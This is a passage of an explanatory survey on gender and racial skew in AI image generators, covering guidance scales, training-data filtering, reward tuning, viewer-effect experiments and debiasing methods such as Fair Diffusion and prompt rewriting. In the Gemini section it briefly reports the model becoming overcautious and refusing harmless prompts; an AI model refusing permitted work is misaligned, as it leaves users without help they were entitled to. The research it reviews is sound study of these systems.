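One setting can make a generator exaggerate even if it has learned its training images perfectly. At each step, the network predicts the noise twice, once with the prompt and once with an empty prompt. The program then exaggerates the difference between the two predictions, which makes the picture fit the prompt more closely. The size of this push is the guidance scale, w. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*, write the distribution that guidance aims for as

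p_w(image | prompt) ∝ p(image) × p(prompt | image)^w

The first factor is the probability of the image without a prompt, and the second measures how well the prompt fits the image. At w = 1, guidance is off and the formula gives the distribution the model learned. Higher values of w favour images that fit the prompt unusually well.

Suppose that a model has learned from pictures of judges that match the US bench, with 66 men for every 34 women. Suppose also that half of the people it draws without a prompt are women, and that all pictures of women fit "judge" equally well, as do all pictures of men. The formula then raises the odds to the power w. At w = 5, they are

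(66/34)⁵ ≈ 27.6 to 1

which leaves about 3.5% women. The closeness to Bloomberg's 3% is a coincidence, and at 7.5, the usual setting for Stable Diffusion 1.5, the same calculation gives 0.7%.

The result also depends on who appears when there is no prompt. The table repeats the calculation for three assumptions about those unprompted images.

| Guidance scale | Women judges if unprompted images are 50% women | If 34% women | If 25% women |
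|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (off) | 34% | 34% | 34% |
| 2 | 21% | 34% | 44% |
| 3 | 12% | 34% | 55% |
| 5 | 3.5% | 34% | 75% |
| 7.5 | 0.7% | 34% | 90% |

Guidance exaggerates whatever distinguishes judges from people in general. It lowers the share of women if they are less common among judges than among the unprompted images, and raises it if they are more common, even though most judges are men.

Real generators follow this arithmetic only roughly. Pictures within a group don't all fit the prompt equally well, and the program applies guidance step by step to noisy images, which doesn't produce exactly the distribution in the formula. Researchers have to run experiments to measure how large the effect is in practice.

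### What happens when researchers change the setting

Kim and colleagues began with coloured digits, where they knew the correct answer. Each digit stood for an occupation and each colour for a gender, and between 20% and 80% of the training images of a digit were red. With guidance off, the colour shares in the model's output were about two percentage points from those in the training images. The gap widened as guidance increased, with about two-thirds of the change between the two lowest settings. They also steered the same model with classifiers, which are separate programs that score how well an image fits its label. Classifiers with opposite biases shifted the output in opposite directions.

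They then compared low and high guidance in two newer generators, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.2, using 25 occupations and four wordings of each prompt. In FLUX.2, higher guidance enlarged the majority in 96.2% of cases for occupations that men dominate in the US, compared with 39.6% for those that women dominate. In Stable Diffusion 3, the figures were much closer, at 75.0% and 70.8%.

The likely cause is that both models produce more women than men when there is no prompt. Kim and colleagues infer this because women's share tended to fall with higher guidance when it started below about 63% in FLUX.2 or 61% in Stable Diffusion 3. By the logic of the table above, higher guidance would reduce women's share in an occupation that starts at 55% women, because their share in the unprompted images is higher. When the researchers shifted the empty prompt towards men, the thresholds moved to 50%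 and 52%, which supports their explanation. They suggest that the female majority may come from developers' attempts to rebalance the training, which would mean that an attempt to include more women has made some occupations more male.

Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025), in *How I Met Your Bias*, found that one trained model could reduce the skew in its training data, with low guidance and few steps, or exaggerate it, with high guidance. They also varied the number of steps that Stable Diffusion 2.1 took to draw "a portrait photo of a lawyer". Men's share rose with the number of steps, from 94.9% to 98.7%, so women went from about one lawyer in 20 to about one in 77. A score for image quality soon stopped improving, but the skew kept growing.

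Roos and colleagues did not count the lawyers in the training images, so the lawyer test shows only that the skew changes. They warn against calling a result "amplification" without such a count. *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025), for instance, uses "amplification" for gaps between the generated images and the US workforce.

Seshadri and colleagues found almost no exaggeration when they used training captions as prompts, although guidance should have exaggerated the skew there too. The most likely reason is that detailed captions often suggest a gender through clothing or activities. If one caption almost certainly describes a man and another a woman, guidance can exaggerate little, and the average stays close to the training data. Guidance can exaggerate the skew more when the prompt is only a job title.

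Guidance is another reason to doubt that a generator has a default free of human choices. At w = 1 the images come closest to what the model learned, but their quality suffers, so someone has to choose a higher value, and that choice also changes how many women appear.

The design of the network may matter too, although the evidence conflicts. *Deeper Diffusion Models Amplify Bias* (2025) trained models on a collection of celebrity faces that was 58.3% female, and found that networks with more layers exaggerated the majority. Zhang and colleagues found that their small model shifted further from its training data than their large one. The two results may be compatible, because Zhang and colleagues enlarged their network by making it wider, not deeper. Neither study used prompts, so guidance towards a prompt can't explain the shifts.

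### Filtering the training images

A developer can also introduce a skew before training starts. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations*, published in 2022, compares two versions of GLIDE, an earlier generator. One was trained on the company's full image collection, and the other on the same collection with violent and sexual images removed. For the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered version produced more men than women, and the filtered version produced almost only men.

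The filter had reduced the frequency of the word "woman" in the captions by 14% and of "man" by 6%. OpenAI suspected that the collection may have contained more sexualised pictures of women, and that the filter may have been more likely to flag women by mistake. The company had set the filter to remove too much rather than too little. It removed about 5% of the data, and most of the removed images did not violate the content policy.

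These percentages are too small to explain the change in CEOs by themselves. If women had been 30% of the pictured CEOs, removing 14% of the women and 6% of the men would have lowered their share to 28%. Either the filter removed far more of the female CEOs than of women in general, or the model exaggerated a small change in its data. The report doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

OpenAI corrected the skew by giving more weight in training to images that resembled the removed ones. A classifier estimated how likely each image was to come from the unfiltered collection, and the weight was

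P(unfiltered | image) / P(filtered | image)

An image with an 80% chance of coming from the unfiltered collection therefore counted 0.8/0.2 = 4 times. After this correction, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" were within about 1% of their original values. For DALL·E 3, OpenAI made the filter less strict, which it says reduced the bias against generating women.

This correction is a form of demographic steering that aims to restore the mix of images from before filtering. Even someone who opposes a mix chosen by the developer might accept it, since it undoes a change the developer caused. It also shows that "the training images" can mean the images before or after filtering. A model could copy the filtered images perfectly and still exaggerate the skew of the images the company originally collected.

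Some generators also filter their output, but this probably matters less. *Uncurated Image-Text Datasets* (2023) used Stable Diffusion to regenerate images from their captions. Women made up 35% of the original images and 52% of those whose regenerated versions the safety checker flagged. It flagged only 36 of 4,614 images, too few to change the overall mix much.

### Tuning for human preferences

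After the main training, many developers tune a generator to produce images that a reward model scores highly. A reward model is a program that scores how good an image is for a prompt, and it often learns to do so from people's ratings. If raters prefer certain faces, the generator can acquire a skew that was not in its original training images. *From Preferences to Prejudice* (2025), a study of video generators, examined how gender and ethnic preferences in such ratings carry over into reward models.

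In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested which images several reward models score highly. They started with pictures of people from known groups and prompts that named no race or gender, then repeatedly adjusted the starting noise to raise the score. With two of the reward models, HPS and ImageReward, a classifier labelled more than 80% of the Black people as white by the end. Raising the ImageReward score also turned more than 39% of the women into men. For pictures of occupations, the scores were correlated with women's share of each job in US labour statistics, so a picture could score higher for showing the expected gender.

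This experiment shows the direction in which the scores shift the images, but it doesn't measure how much tuning would change the generator's ordinary output, because the generator was never changed. Developers can combine scores or stop tuning early, so the effect on a finished product could be much smaller than in the experiment.

Outsiders can't measure amplification in the strict sense for most current generators. Kim and colleagues note that the training data for Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.2 is not public. Researchers can change the guidance in these open models and observe the effect, but can't count the judges in the training images.

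### Training on generated images

Generated pictures now appear all over the web, where developers may collect them to train new models. If women are 25% of the engineers in a collection, and generated pictures in which women are 10% of the engineers replace half of it, women's share falls to 17.5%. A model trained on that collection might show an even smaller share, and the decline could continue with each generation of models.

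Chen, Hirota and colleagues (2024), in *Would Deep Generative Models Amplify Bias in Future Models?*, tested whether training on generated images makes new models more biased. They replaced between 20% and 100% of the images in two collections with versions generated by Stable Diffusion, then trained new models on the altered collections. Bias increased on some measures and decreased on others, with no consistent trend. They suggest that the original collections may already have had similar biases, and that Stable Diffusion's blurry faces may have kept the new models from learning much about gender or race.

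This is only mildly reassuring, because the new models matched images with texts or wrote captions, and none of them generated images. Chen and colleagues also used the original captions as prompts, and Seshadri and colleagues found almost no amplification under that condition. Images that people generate from short prompts and post online would probably add a stronger skew.

Feedback does not have to favour men. *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models* (2026) repeatedly had one model describe a picture and another draw a new one from the description. The people in the pictures tended to become younger and more often female. These pictures were about emotions such as sadness, though, and a loop that started with judges might drift the other way.

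## Do skewed images change what people believe and do?

Seeing ten male judges in a row may not change what someone believes. If it doesn't, most practical reasons for worrying about the mix of people in generated images disappear. Proportional representation matters most if viewers learn from pictures how common women are in a job. The case for equal shares in high-status roles also requires pictures to affect how people think about women, or what girls hope to become. But large effects would also weaken the case for equal shares, because pictures in which half of firefighters are women would mislead viewers. If the effects are small, developers have less reason to change the mix.

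Researchers have studied how skewed images affect viewers' estimates of who does a job, their stereotyped associations, their choices about other people and their own ambitions. The evidence is strongest for estimates and weakest for ambitions.

### Estimates of who does a job

The first experiment used image search. In *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations*, Kay, Matuszek and Munson (2015) asked Americans on a paid online task site what percentage of people in various occupations were women. They also asked about education, job growth and prestige to disguise the purpose. Two weeks later, participants saw search results in which the researchers had set the share of women. They chose one picture for an imaginary business presentation, then answered the same questions again. The account of the experiment does not give the number of participants.

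With all figures in percent, the fitted result was

later estimate = 7.4 + 0.803 × earlier estimate + 0.070 × women's share of the pictures

The last coefficient has a 95% interval from about 0.02 to 0.12. The table applies the formula to someone who first guessed that 34% of judges are women. This is only an illustration, since Kay and colleagues fitted the formula to many occupations together.

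| Women in the pictures | Predicted later estimate |
|---|---|
| 3% | 34.9% |
| 34% | 37.1% |
| 50% | 38.2% |
| 100% | 41.7% |

Replacing pictures in which 3% of judges are women with pictures that match the US bench would raise people's estimate of women's share of judges by about two percentage points. Showing equal shares of women and men would raise it by only one more point. So after a single viewing, the choice between these two baselines hardly affects what people believe about the bench.

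Participants already knew a good deal, since their first estimates explained about 72% of the variation in the real figures. They saw the pictures after the two-week gap, so the experiment doesn't show that the effect lasted.

AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki (2024), in *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization*, tested the same outcome with generated images in preregistered experiments. US participants saw six pictures of accountants, tailors or "math scientists" and then estimated what percentage of Americans in that job are men. Some saw six men generated by SDXL, and others saw three men and three women generated by a version the researchers had modified. People who saw only men gave higher estimates than 135 others who saw no pictures, and people who saw the even mix gave lower ones. The article reports significance levels and a chart, but not the differences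 in percentage points.

Six men in a row is a realistic result for these jobs. In the same paper's audit, women made up 9.3% of the accountants SDXL generated, 4.3% of the math scientists and 0.6% of the tailors. A set of six images would therefore contain no women 56% of the time for accountants, 77% for math scientists and 97% for tailors.

A parallel experiment on race showed participants images of chefs, dietitians and journalists. Seeing six white faces did not significantly raise their estimates of the share of people in the job who are white, but seeing six faces of different races lowered them. AlDahoul and colleagues describe this as a reduction in bias. But only one of those six faces was white, a far smaller share than in the American workforce, so some participants' estimates may have become less accurate. Whether the change is an improvement depends on whether the aim is accuracy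 or a weaker stereotype.

The procedure probably enlarged the effects. In the job experiment on race, for instance, participants had to record the perceived gender of each person pictured, and they gave their estimates right after the last picture. Some may have guessed what the researchers were looking for. Still, the experiments show that generated pictures can change people's estimates, at least for a few minutes.

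### Stereotyped associations

A person can know that many physicists are women and still think of a man first. *Online images amplify gender bias* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues, 2024) measured such associations in a nationally representative US sample, in which 423 people completed the task. Participants searched Google for 22 occupations and uploaded either a picture or a text description of each. A control group searched for unrelated things such as apples and guitars. After each search, participants rated which gender they associated with an occupation, from −1 for women to 1 for men.

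Ratings in the image group averaged 0.06 further from zero than in either of the other groups, which did not differ from each other. Texts often leave gender out, but people who had uploaded pictures gave stronger ratings (0.41 against 0.35) even when both the text and the picture indicated a gender. The experiment replicated an earlier one by the same team. Because the experiment compared pictures with text, it can't show what a more balanced set of pictures would have done.

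The clearest result for generated images comes from *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024). Stable Diffusion drew white men in 85% of its pictures of financial managers, although men of all races hold 44% of those jobs in the US. In each of 100 rounds, participants saw photographs of six people (a man and a woman from each of three racial groups) and picked the person they thought most likely to be a financial manager. They then looked at the generated pictures, three at a time for 1.5 seconds, and repeated the task. A control group looked at abstract patterns instead. The two groups had 100 people in total.

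| Share of choices | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| White men, after generated managers | 32.4% | 38.2% |
| White men, after abstract patterns | 28.4% | 27.3% |
| Women of all groups, after generated managers | 46.3% | 41.6% |
| Women of all groups, after abstract patterns | 50.8% | 52.2% |

Choices of white men rose by about seven percentage points relative to the control group. The 95% interval runs from 1 to 13 points, so the size is uncertain. The effect was 0.46 standard deviations, which psychologists usually call medium. A second experiment with a slightly different task gave the same result, but Glickman and Sharot did not test how long the shift lasts. The percentages are also not estimates of the workforce, because someone who thinks white men are the largest single group, at 30%, could sensibly pick the white man every time.

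A larger study found no such harm, though it measured a bias less directly related to what the pictures showed. *Biased AI Outputs Can Impact Humans' Implicit Bias* (Sim, Brigham and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 1,881 Americans. Participants tried what they believed was a new image generator, which returned four SDXL pictures for each of 12 occupations, such as physicist and nurse. The researchers controlled how many of the four showed the stereotyped gender. Participants then took an implicit association test, which times how fast people sort words. People who sort faster when "he" and "genius" share a key than when "she" and "genius" do are scored as associating men with brilliance.

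The table gives the average scores. A higher score means a stronger link, and a blank means the experiment did not include that group.

| What participants saw | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only objects, such as books | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| No pictures at all | | 0.18 | |
| Stereotyped gender in all four pictures | 0.18 | | |
| Stereotyped gender in three, with the fourth picked at random | 0.15 | | |
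| Two women and two men | 0.22 | | 0.17 |
| Opposite gender in all four | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

Stereotyped pictures did not strengthen the link, and the first experiment was large enough to make an increase of more than about 0.16 standard deviations unlikely. Pictures split evenly between women and men did not weaken it either, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes to change attitudes by showing equal shares.

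Pictures that reversed every stereotype seemed to help in Study 1. In Study 2 they helped only compared with seeing no pictures, and in Study 3 they made no difference. Weighting the three comparisons with the object pictures by sample size gives an average reduction of about 0.11 standard deviations, with an interval from roughly −0.01 to 0.23, which is too weak to rely on. Such pictures would also be unpopular as a remedy, since only 4% of Study 3 participants chose them as their preferred policy.

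These results are compatible with Glickman and Sharot's. Pictures of male financial managers bear directly on who manages finances, but only indirectly on whether men are more brilliant, so pictures may change beliefs about a particular job more easily than general attitudes to women. Sim and colleagues also suggest that brief exposure may be too little to strengthen an already strong association.

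### Choices about other people

The evidence on hiring comes from image search. In a 2022 study by Vlasceanu and Amodio, as summarised by Sim and colleagues, people who saw stereotyped search results for an occupation favoured men more in hiring decisions than people who saw less stereotyped results. Glickman and Sharot asked participants to guess who already had a job, so the task did not test whom they would hire.

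*Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* (Allan, Azcona and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments in which 782 people formed first impressions of strangers from photographs. Gender-stereotyped character traits written by an AI model made those impressions more stereotyped. A list of traits describes someone's character much more directly than a picture does, so this is weak evidence about the effect of AI-generated pictures of judges.

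The evidence is better on which pictures people choose to use. *Stereotypes in Artificial Intelligence-Generated Content* (Gao, Xia and Zhong, 2025) reports five experiments with 2,994 US adults, which found that people chose stereotyped pictures more often when more of the pictures on offer were stereotyped. Kay and colleagues had found that people illustrating an occupation preferred pictures of the gender that dominates it. If users of image generators do the same, the judges in their slides and articles will be male even more often than the judges the generators draw.

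The results so far give little reason to expect that a label or warning would be enough if a developer left the mix of images unchanged. In AlDahoul and colleagues' experiments, it made no significant difference whether participants believed the pictures came from an AI model or an artist. Glickman and Sharot found that a label could increase an AI system's influence. In a separate task, participants judged whether groups of faces looked more happy or more sad, and a biased program then gave its own answer. By the last round, people who knew it was a program answered "sad" 61% of the time, compared with 55% for those who thought it was another person, when the correct figure was 50%. Gao and colleagues found that making people aware of stereotypes led them to avoid ones they considered harmful, but not ones they considered harmless. Many people would probably consider the stereotype of a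 male judge harmless.

### Viewers' own ambitions

Hammad and Sowah worry that stereotyped pictures limit people's sense of who can succeed. Of the concerns about skewed images, this one has the least direct support. None of the experiments on generated images described here asked participants what job they wanted or tracked what they later studied or applied for.

The claim that skewed images change what people believe and do rests on research into other media. AlDahoul and colleagues cite work suggesting that seeing women in science can motivate girls to enter it. Kay and colleagues cite an experiment in which playing a sexualised female character in a video game lowered women's confidence in their own abilities. Metaxa and colleagues came closer to the question in a 2021 study of image search, which examined people's sense of belonging in an occupation. A sense of belonging among judges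 may be a step towards becoming a judge, but many people never consider entering professions where they feel welcome.

Television role models also differ from generated pictures. Viewers may follow a fictional lawyer for years and know her cases, colleagues and flaws, while a generated judge has no story and may appear for two seconds beside a headline. Generated images therefore may not have the same effects as television role models. An experiment could partly test this by showing law students different sets of generated judges and asking them some weeks later whether they had considered a judicial career.

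### From a laboratory to daily life

All these experiments used short exposures, and most measured the result immediately. Supporters of stronger action reply that people see pictures every day, so small effects could add up. They can cite cultivation theory, which holds that long exposure to television shapes viewers' beliefs about the world. Kay and colleagues use it to suggest that repeated exposure to search results might also shape beliefs.

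The effect of repeatedly seeing skewed images depends largely on whether the effect of one viewing lasts until the next. Suppose that each set of pictures moves a person's estimate 7% of the way towards the mix it shows. Someone who thinks 34% of judges are women, and then sees pictures of judges in which only 3% are women, will lower their estimate to about 32%. If nothing fades, ten viewings will lower it to about 18%. If each effect fades completely before the next viewing, the estimate will never fall below about 32%. Kay and colleagues' data are consistent with both outcomes.

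Guilbeault and colleagues found some evidence that the effect lasts. Three days after the task, people who had searched for images still scored higher than the control group on a test of how strongly they associated men with science and women with the arts. The researchers call their results from this test only suggestive, because its scores had varied between their two studies. A three-day follow-up also can't show whether the effect lasts for years.

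Sim and colleagues found that more frequent users of image generators tended to express more sexist views, with correlations between 0.13 and 0.21 in their second experiment. The generators might have contributed to these views, but frequent users may have differed from other people before they started, and a survey taken at one time can't distinguish between these explanations.

These studies also don't measure how many generated images people see. Glickman and Sharot cite an estimate of 15 billion AI-generated images online, but that counts images rather than viewings. The effect on beliefs about judges depends on how many generated judges a person notices in a year, and how many real or fictional ones they see in the news, films and television. If the generated ones are a small fraction, even a large skew will have little influence, though that could change as publishers replace stock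 photographs with generated pictures.

A small effect on each person can still matter across a population. A two-point shift in everyone's estimate of women judges would probably change very few decisions. A seven-point shift in whom people picture as a financial manager might matter more, if it occurred among the people who recruit financial managers. Research on generated images has yet to test whether such shifts in belief change people's decisions.

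The findings for these occupations also may not apply to the prompts that made the subject famous. AlDahoul and colleagues, Glickman and Sharot, and Sim and colleagues showed participants no pictures of judges. Most people know few judges personally, so images might change their estimates for judges more than those for nurses or teachers. But they have seen many courtrooms on screen, which could make their estimates change less.

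Evidence of an effect on viewers is thinner for crime images. AlDahoul and colleagues audited SDXL's pictures of "criminal" and "terrorist" and found that most of the criminals were Black and none of the terrorists were white, but they did not show these pictures to viewers. The claim that such images make viewers more suspicious of Black or Middle Eastern men is a reasonable extrapolation, but the effect has not been measured. An experiment could test whether the images change how people assess an ambiguous suspect or a proposed sentence, though researchers would have to weigh the risk of strengthening that suspicion in the participants.

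Smith and colleagues write that generated images could cause harm by shifting beliefs about what is typical, and they cite Kay's and Guilbeault's studies of image search as support. There is now direct evidence that generated images also affect people's estimates of who does a job, but effects on hiring and ambition are still inferred from research on image search.

### Can a picture be wrong if it changes nobody's mind?

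Skewed images can cause some harms without changing anyone's mind. If a newspaper drew every thief as a Black man, its Black readers could reasonably feel insulted even if no reader's opinion of Black people changed. On this view, the wrong is treating a group with contempt, which would still be wrong if an experiment found that the images had no effect on viewers.

People can object to a picture for what it expresses, even if it doesn't change anyone's beliefs. The usual vocabulary obscures this. Sim and colleagues describe "representational harm" as unfair depiction that affects people's beliefs about a group, and through those beliefs the group's experiences and status. Taken literally, that makes a demeaning picture harmless if it leaves beliefs unchanged. Smith and colleagues review interviews and focus groups in which participants described skewed images as disparaging. That is evidence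 of offence, which is a harm in itself, but the argument that a picture expresses contempt would hold even if the people depicted never saw it.

A critic can object that contempt requires someone who feels it, and that an image generator has no opinion of anyone and its developer may never have thought about thieves. This objection is reasonable for the first such picture but much weaker after an audit. A company that knows what its product draws for "a thug" and keeps selling it unchanged is more like a publisher who reprints an old caricature.

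Critics can also object that the argument has no clear limit, because people disagree about what is demeaning and no measurement can settle the disagreement. A developer who removed every picture that somebody found insulting would have few left. History helps with the clearest cases, such as the association between Black men and crime, which people have long used to justify mistreating Black men, but it helps less in judging a picture of a smiling nurse or a stern professor.

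This argument is harder to apply to judges than to thugs. A picture of a male judge insults nobody, and the shortage of women shows only across many pictures. Kay and colleagues quote earlier research on television, which held that leaving a group out can imply that its members are "unimportant, inconsequential, and powerless". People who often use a generator that almost never draws a woman as a judge might get that message. But the objection is to near-absence, so it gives no reason to prefer 50% women to 34%, because neither share suggests that women don't belong on the bench.

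## Can developers change the mix without producing false images?

A developer who wants a generator to draw more women as judges has to avoid making other pictures false. Many judges are women, so a picture of a woman judge isn't false, but a picture of a woman as pope would be. Most methods for changing the mix of people shown make pictures of jobs more varied, but some also change who appears in pictures of historical figures.

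### Words added to the prompt

The simplest method edits the user's prompt and leaves the generator unchanged. A program checks whether the prompt describes a person without specifying gender or race. If so, it picks a group at random, using odds the developer has set, and adds a word for that group. With a 34% target for women, "a photo of a judge" would become "a photo of a female judge" about one time in three. Nizam and Davis's system also adds words, but it lets users set the target and fixes the number of pictures per group in advance.

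A looser version adds a general request for fairness to the prompt without specifying whom to draw. Shen and colleagues tested this on Stable Diffusion 1.5 by adding a clause saying that anyone can do the job, whatever their gender. Across 50 occupations, the average gap between men's and women's shares fell only from 67 to 56 percentage points. The effect was probably small largely because the clause doesn't specify a woman in any particular picture.

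### Guidance during generation

Another method leaves the prompt alone and steers the picture while the generator is removing noise. Ordinary guidance already pushes each noise prediction towards the prompt. In *Fair Diffusion*, Friedrich and colleagues add a second push:

ε̄ = ε(z) + s × [ε(z, prompt) − ε(z)] + γ(z, instructions)

Here z is the noisy picture, ε the predicted noise, s the guidance scale and γ the extra push. A lookup table lists the occupations that need correcting. When a prompt mentions one of them, the program steers the picture towards "female person" and away from "male person", or the reverse, choosing at random with even odds. Developers could change the target by setting the odds to 70:30, without retraining the model.

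Friedrich and colleagues generated 250 images for each of about 150 occupations. After correction, women made up between 46% and 54% of the images for all six occupations presented individually. The median was also within that range, both for occupations that were mostly female in the training images and for those that were mostly male. Some occupations still fell outside it, but with 250 images, that would happen by chance about one time in five even if each image were equally likely to show a woman or a man. "Dishwasher" failed because the word also means a machine. The pictures otherwise changed little, because each corrected version started from the same noise as the original.

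Forcing an individual picture to change can damage it. Parihar and colleagues sorted generated faces by a classifier's confidence that they were female, then steered them towards male. Faces near the boundary between female and male changed easily, while clearly female ones came out distorted. Some features have already formed by the time a half-finished face is clear enough for the classifier to guide the change.

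They steer a whole batch at once. A small classifier estimates the mix in the batch from the network's internal features, and the program pushes the batch towards the target, mostly by changing the faces that need the least alteration. This produces better pictures, but it needs a batch, so it can't help someone who asks for a single picture of a judge.

### Further training

Shen and colleagues changed the model itself. Their training program repeats four steps:

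1. The model generates a batch of pictures for one occupation.
2. A classifier estimates the gender and race of each face.
3. The program works out which faces to change so that the batch reaches the target with the least total change.
4. It adjusts the model to move those faces towards their assigned groups, with penalties for unrealistic faces and for altering the rest of the picture.

They trained on 1,000 occupations and tested on 50 others. The table gives their average bias scores. A score of 0 means equal shares, and the maximum is 1 for gender and 0.5 for race.

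| Training aimed to balance | Gender score | Race score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original model) | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| Gender | 0.23 | 0.44 |
| Race | 0.74 | 0.12 |
| Both | 0.16 | 0.09 |

The gender-only result is better than it looks, because even a perfectly balanced generator would score about 0.10 by chance with the 60 images per occupation used in that test. The images also matched their prompts as well as before, as measured by CLIP.

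The side effects are more worrying. Training for race alone made the gender skew worse, and training for both race and gender lowered the share of older people from 20% to 15%. Shen and colleagues corrected this drop by adding an age target, which they set separately within each combination of gender and race. Otherwise, the model might have met the target by drawing young white women and old Black men.

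Training can also change the classifier's labels without changing what people see. When Shen and colleagues trained the network that removes the noise, skin texture sometimes got worse, and some faces that the classifier labeled as one gender looked like the other to people. They recommend training the text encoder instead.

*FairImagen* (Fu, Brown and colleagues, 2025) avoids retraining by editing the encoded prompt. It uses example prompts, such as "a lady playing computer", to find the directions in the encoding that separate demographic groups, then removes as much of them as it can while keeping the rest of the prompt's meaning. Removing them completely can make faces look too neutral, so the program adds some random variation back. The method made the mix more even, but moderately reduced image quality and how well pictures matched their prompts. However, Fu and colleagues measured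 the mix with DeepFace, which often mistakes generated women for men.

Most of these methods can aim for any mix. *FairGen* (2025), which also steers towards a chosen distribution, explicitly leaves open which distribution is fair. But a method that can produce 50% women for "a judge" doesn't automatically exclude "a pope", where the mix should not be changed.

### DALL·E 2 in 2022

In July 2022, OpenAI introduced a technique in DALL·E 2 for prompts that describe a person without specifying race or gender, such as "firefighter". According to OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2*, users were 12 times more likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds after the change. The announcement doesn't give the starting rate, but it can't have been above about 8%, since 12 times any higher rate would exceed 100%.

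According to New Scientist's *AI art tool DALL-E 2 adds 'black' or 'female'* (2022), Richard Zhang of Adobe Research gave DALL·E 2 the unfinished prompt "a person holding a sign that says". It drew a Black woman whose sign read "BLACK", presumably because the system had added that word to the end of the prompt. An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed that the system added a race and gender, "with weights based on the world's population".

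The target was therefore the base rate for all of humanity rather than for firefighters or judges. That would mean almost equal numbers of men and women, and most of the people would be Asian. Later audits, such as *Stable Bias*, still found fewer women than men in DALL·E 2's pictures. Either the added words often had no effect, or the researchers used a form of access that didn't add them.

Sandra Wachter of the University of Oxford called the change a "sticking plaster" because it left the underlying culture as it was. The rule for when to apply it had a more practical weakness. A program that checked only whether a prompt mentioned race or gender would treat "a German soldier in 1943" the same way as "a firefighter", since neither prompt mentions them.

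### Gemini in 2024

Google launched image generation in its Gemini app in early February 2024 and stopped it from drawing people about three weeks later. Critics including Elon Musk had called the company "woke" after Gemini misrepresented the race of historical figures (Morris, 2024, *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*). The pictures included racially mixed Wehrmacht soldiers and Vikings, as well as female popes (Friedrich, Welsch and colleagues, 2025, *Beyond Overcorrection*).

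In Google's February 23 explanation, *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024) wrote that the company had tuned Gemini to show a range of people because its users come from all over the world. The tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become too cautious and was refusing harmless prompts.

Raghavan still defended the aim, arguing that someone who asks for football players may want a range of people, while someone who asks for "a Black teacher in a classroom" should get exactly that. On this account, Google had a reasonable goal and applied it too widely. Google has an interest in that explanation, because a missing exception is less embarrassing than a bad goal. Raghavan gave no target percentages and didn't describe the tuning, so outsiders can't check the explanation against Gemini, though they can test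 for the same problem in other generators.

### What diversity instructions cost in accuracy

Wan, Wu and colleagues built a test from 756 groups of participants in historical events, such as the soldiers in a particular battle, for *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation* (2024). They used a language model to generate the events and to label, from Wikipedia passages, which races or genders took part. Two people checked 130 of the entries and found about 93% of the labels correct.

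The researchers then asked DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2 for pictures of the participants, with and without a diversity instruction. One version of the instruction asked for people "from diverse racial groups", and the other suggested that anyone could have had the role, regardless of race. FairFace classified the faces into seven racial groups.

The table shows DALL·E 3's results for race. The accuracy column gives the share of the seven groups that each picture correctly included or left out. The last column is the average number of groups shown minus the number that took part, converted from the paper's percentages.

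| Prompt | Accuracy | Surplus racial groups per picture |
|---|---|---|
| No diversity instruction | 64.9% | 1.3 |
| "Diverse racial groups" | 56.6% | 2.0 |
| "Anyone could have this role" | 56.4% | 2.2 |
| "Diverse racial groups", plus retrieved facts | 68.6% | 1.0 |
| "Anyone could have this role", plus retrieved facts | 69.5% | 1.0 |

The instructions made the pictures less accurate, but most of the error was already there. Without any instruction, DALL·E 3 got about 2.5 of the seven groups wrong in each picture, and either instruction raised this to about 3. Some of the original error may come from FairFace, because one mislabelled face in a crowd adds a whole group.

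Wan and colleagues report an average increase in excess diversity of 182%, which makes the effect sound larger than it looks in their table. The average combines increases of about 50% and 63% for race with increases of more than 300% for gender. The race results are the safer guide. The gender increases are so large mainly because they start from a very small excess, and one row of the gender results is identical for DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion on all four measures, which is probably a copying error.

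The last two rows of the table are the most encouraging. Before each image was generated, a language model was given Wikipedia passages about the event and added details about the participants to the prompt. The resulting images were more accurate than those made with no diversity instruction. Asking the language model only to think step by step worked less well, partly because it could write that only men had taken part and then plan to include women anyway.

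This test favors the remedy because the researchers retrieved the facts with the same kind of searches they used to create the correct answers. An independent set of answers would probably show a smaller improvement. Even so, the results show that a generator can follow a diversity instruction without contradicting facts about the people it draws, if it is given those facts.

### OpenAI's figures for 2025

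OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (March 2025) gives the most detailed demographic results of any developer discussed here. It compares GPT-4o's built-in image generator with DALL·E 3 on underspecified prompts such as "a doctor", with 20 pictures per prompt. A separate test used prompts that imply who should appear, such as "the founding fathers".

| Result | DALL·E 3 | 4o image generation |
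|---|---|---|
| Men, in pictures of individuals | 86% | 79% |
| White people, in pictures of individuals | 90% | 67% |
| Black people, in pictures of individuals | 0% | 19% |
| Prompts that produced both genders in 20 pictures | 35% | 46% |
| Entropy for gender | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| Pictures with the expected groups, for prompts that imply them | 92% | 97% |

The newer generator, 4o, was both more varied and more accurate about history than DALL·E 3, so greater variety doesn't have to make historical pictures worse. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of steering, because 4o also works differently and follows prompts better. With a score of 97%, 4o still makes some errors. If they were spread evenly, a user who asked for four pictures of the founding fathers would get at least one wrong about 11% of the time, compared with 28% for DALL·E 3.

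The 86% for DALL·E 3 helps explain why Hammad and Sowah found mostly women in its pictures of jobs, while Leppälampi and colleagues found 87% men. OpenAI, like Leppälampi and colleagues, tested DALL·E 3 through a chat model. Their prompts differed, but the close match supports the idea that how testers accessed the model explains much of the disagreement.

#### Why the entropy is so low

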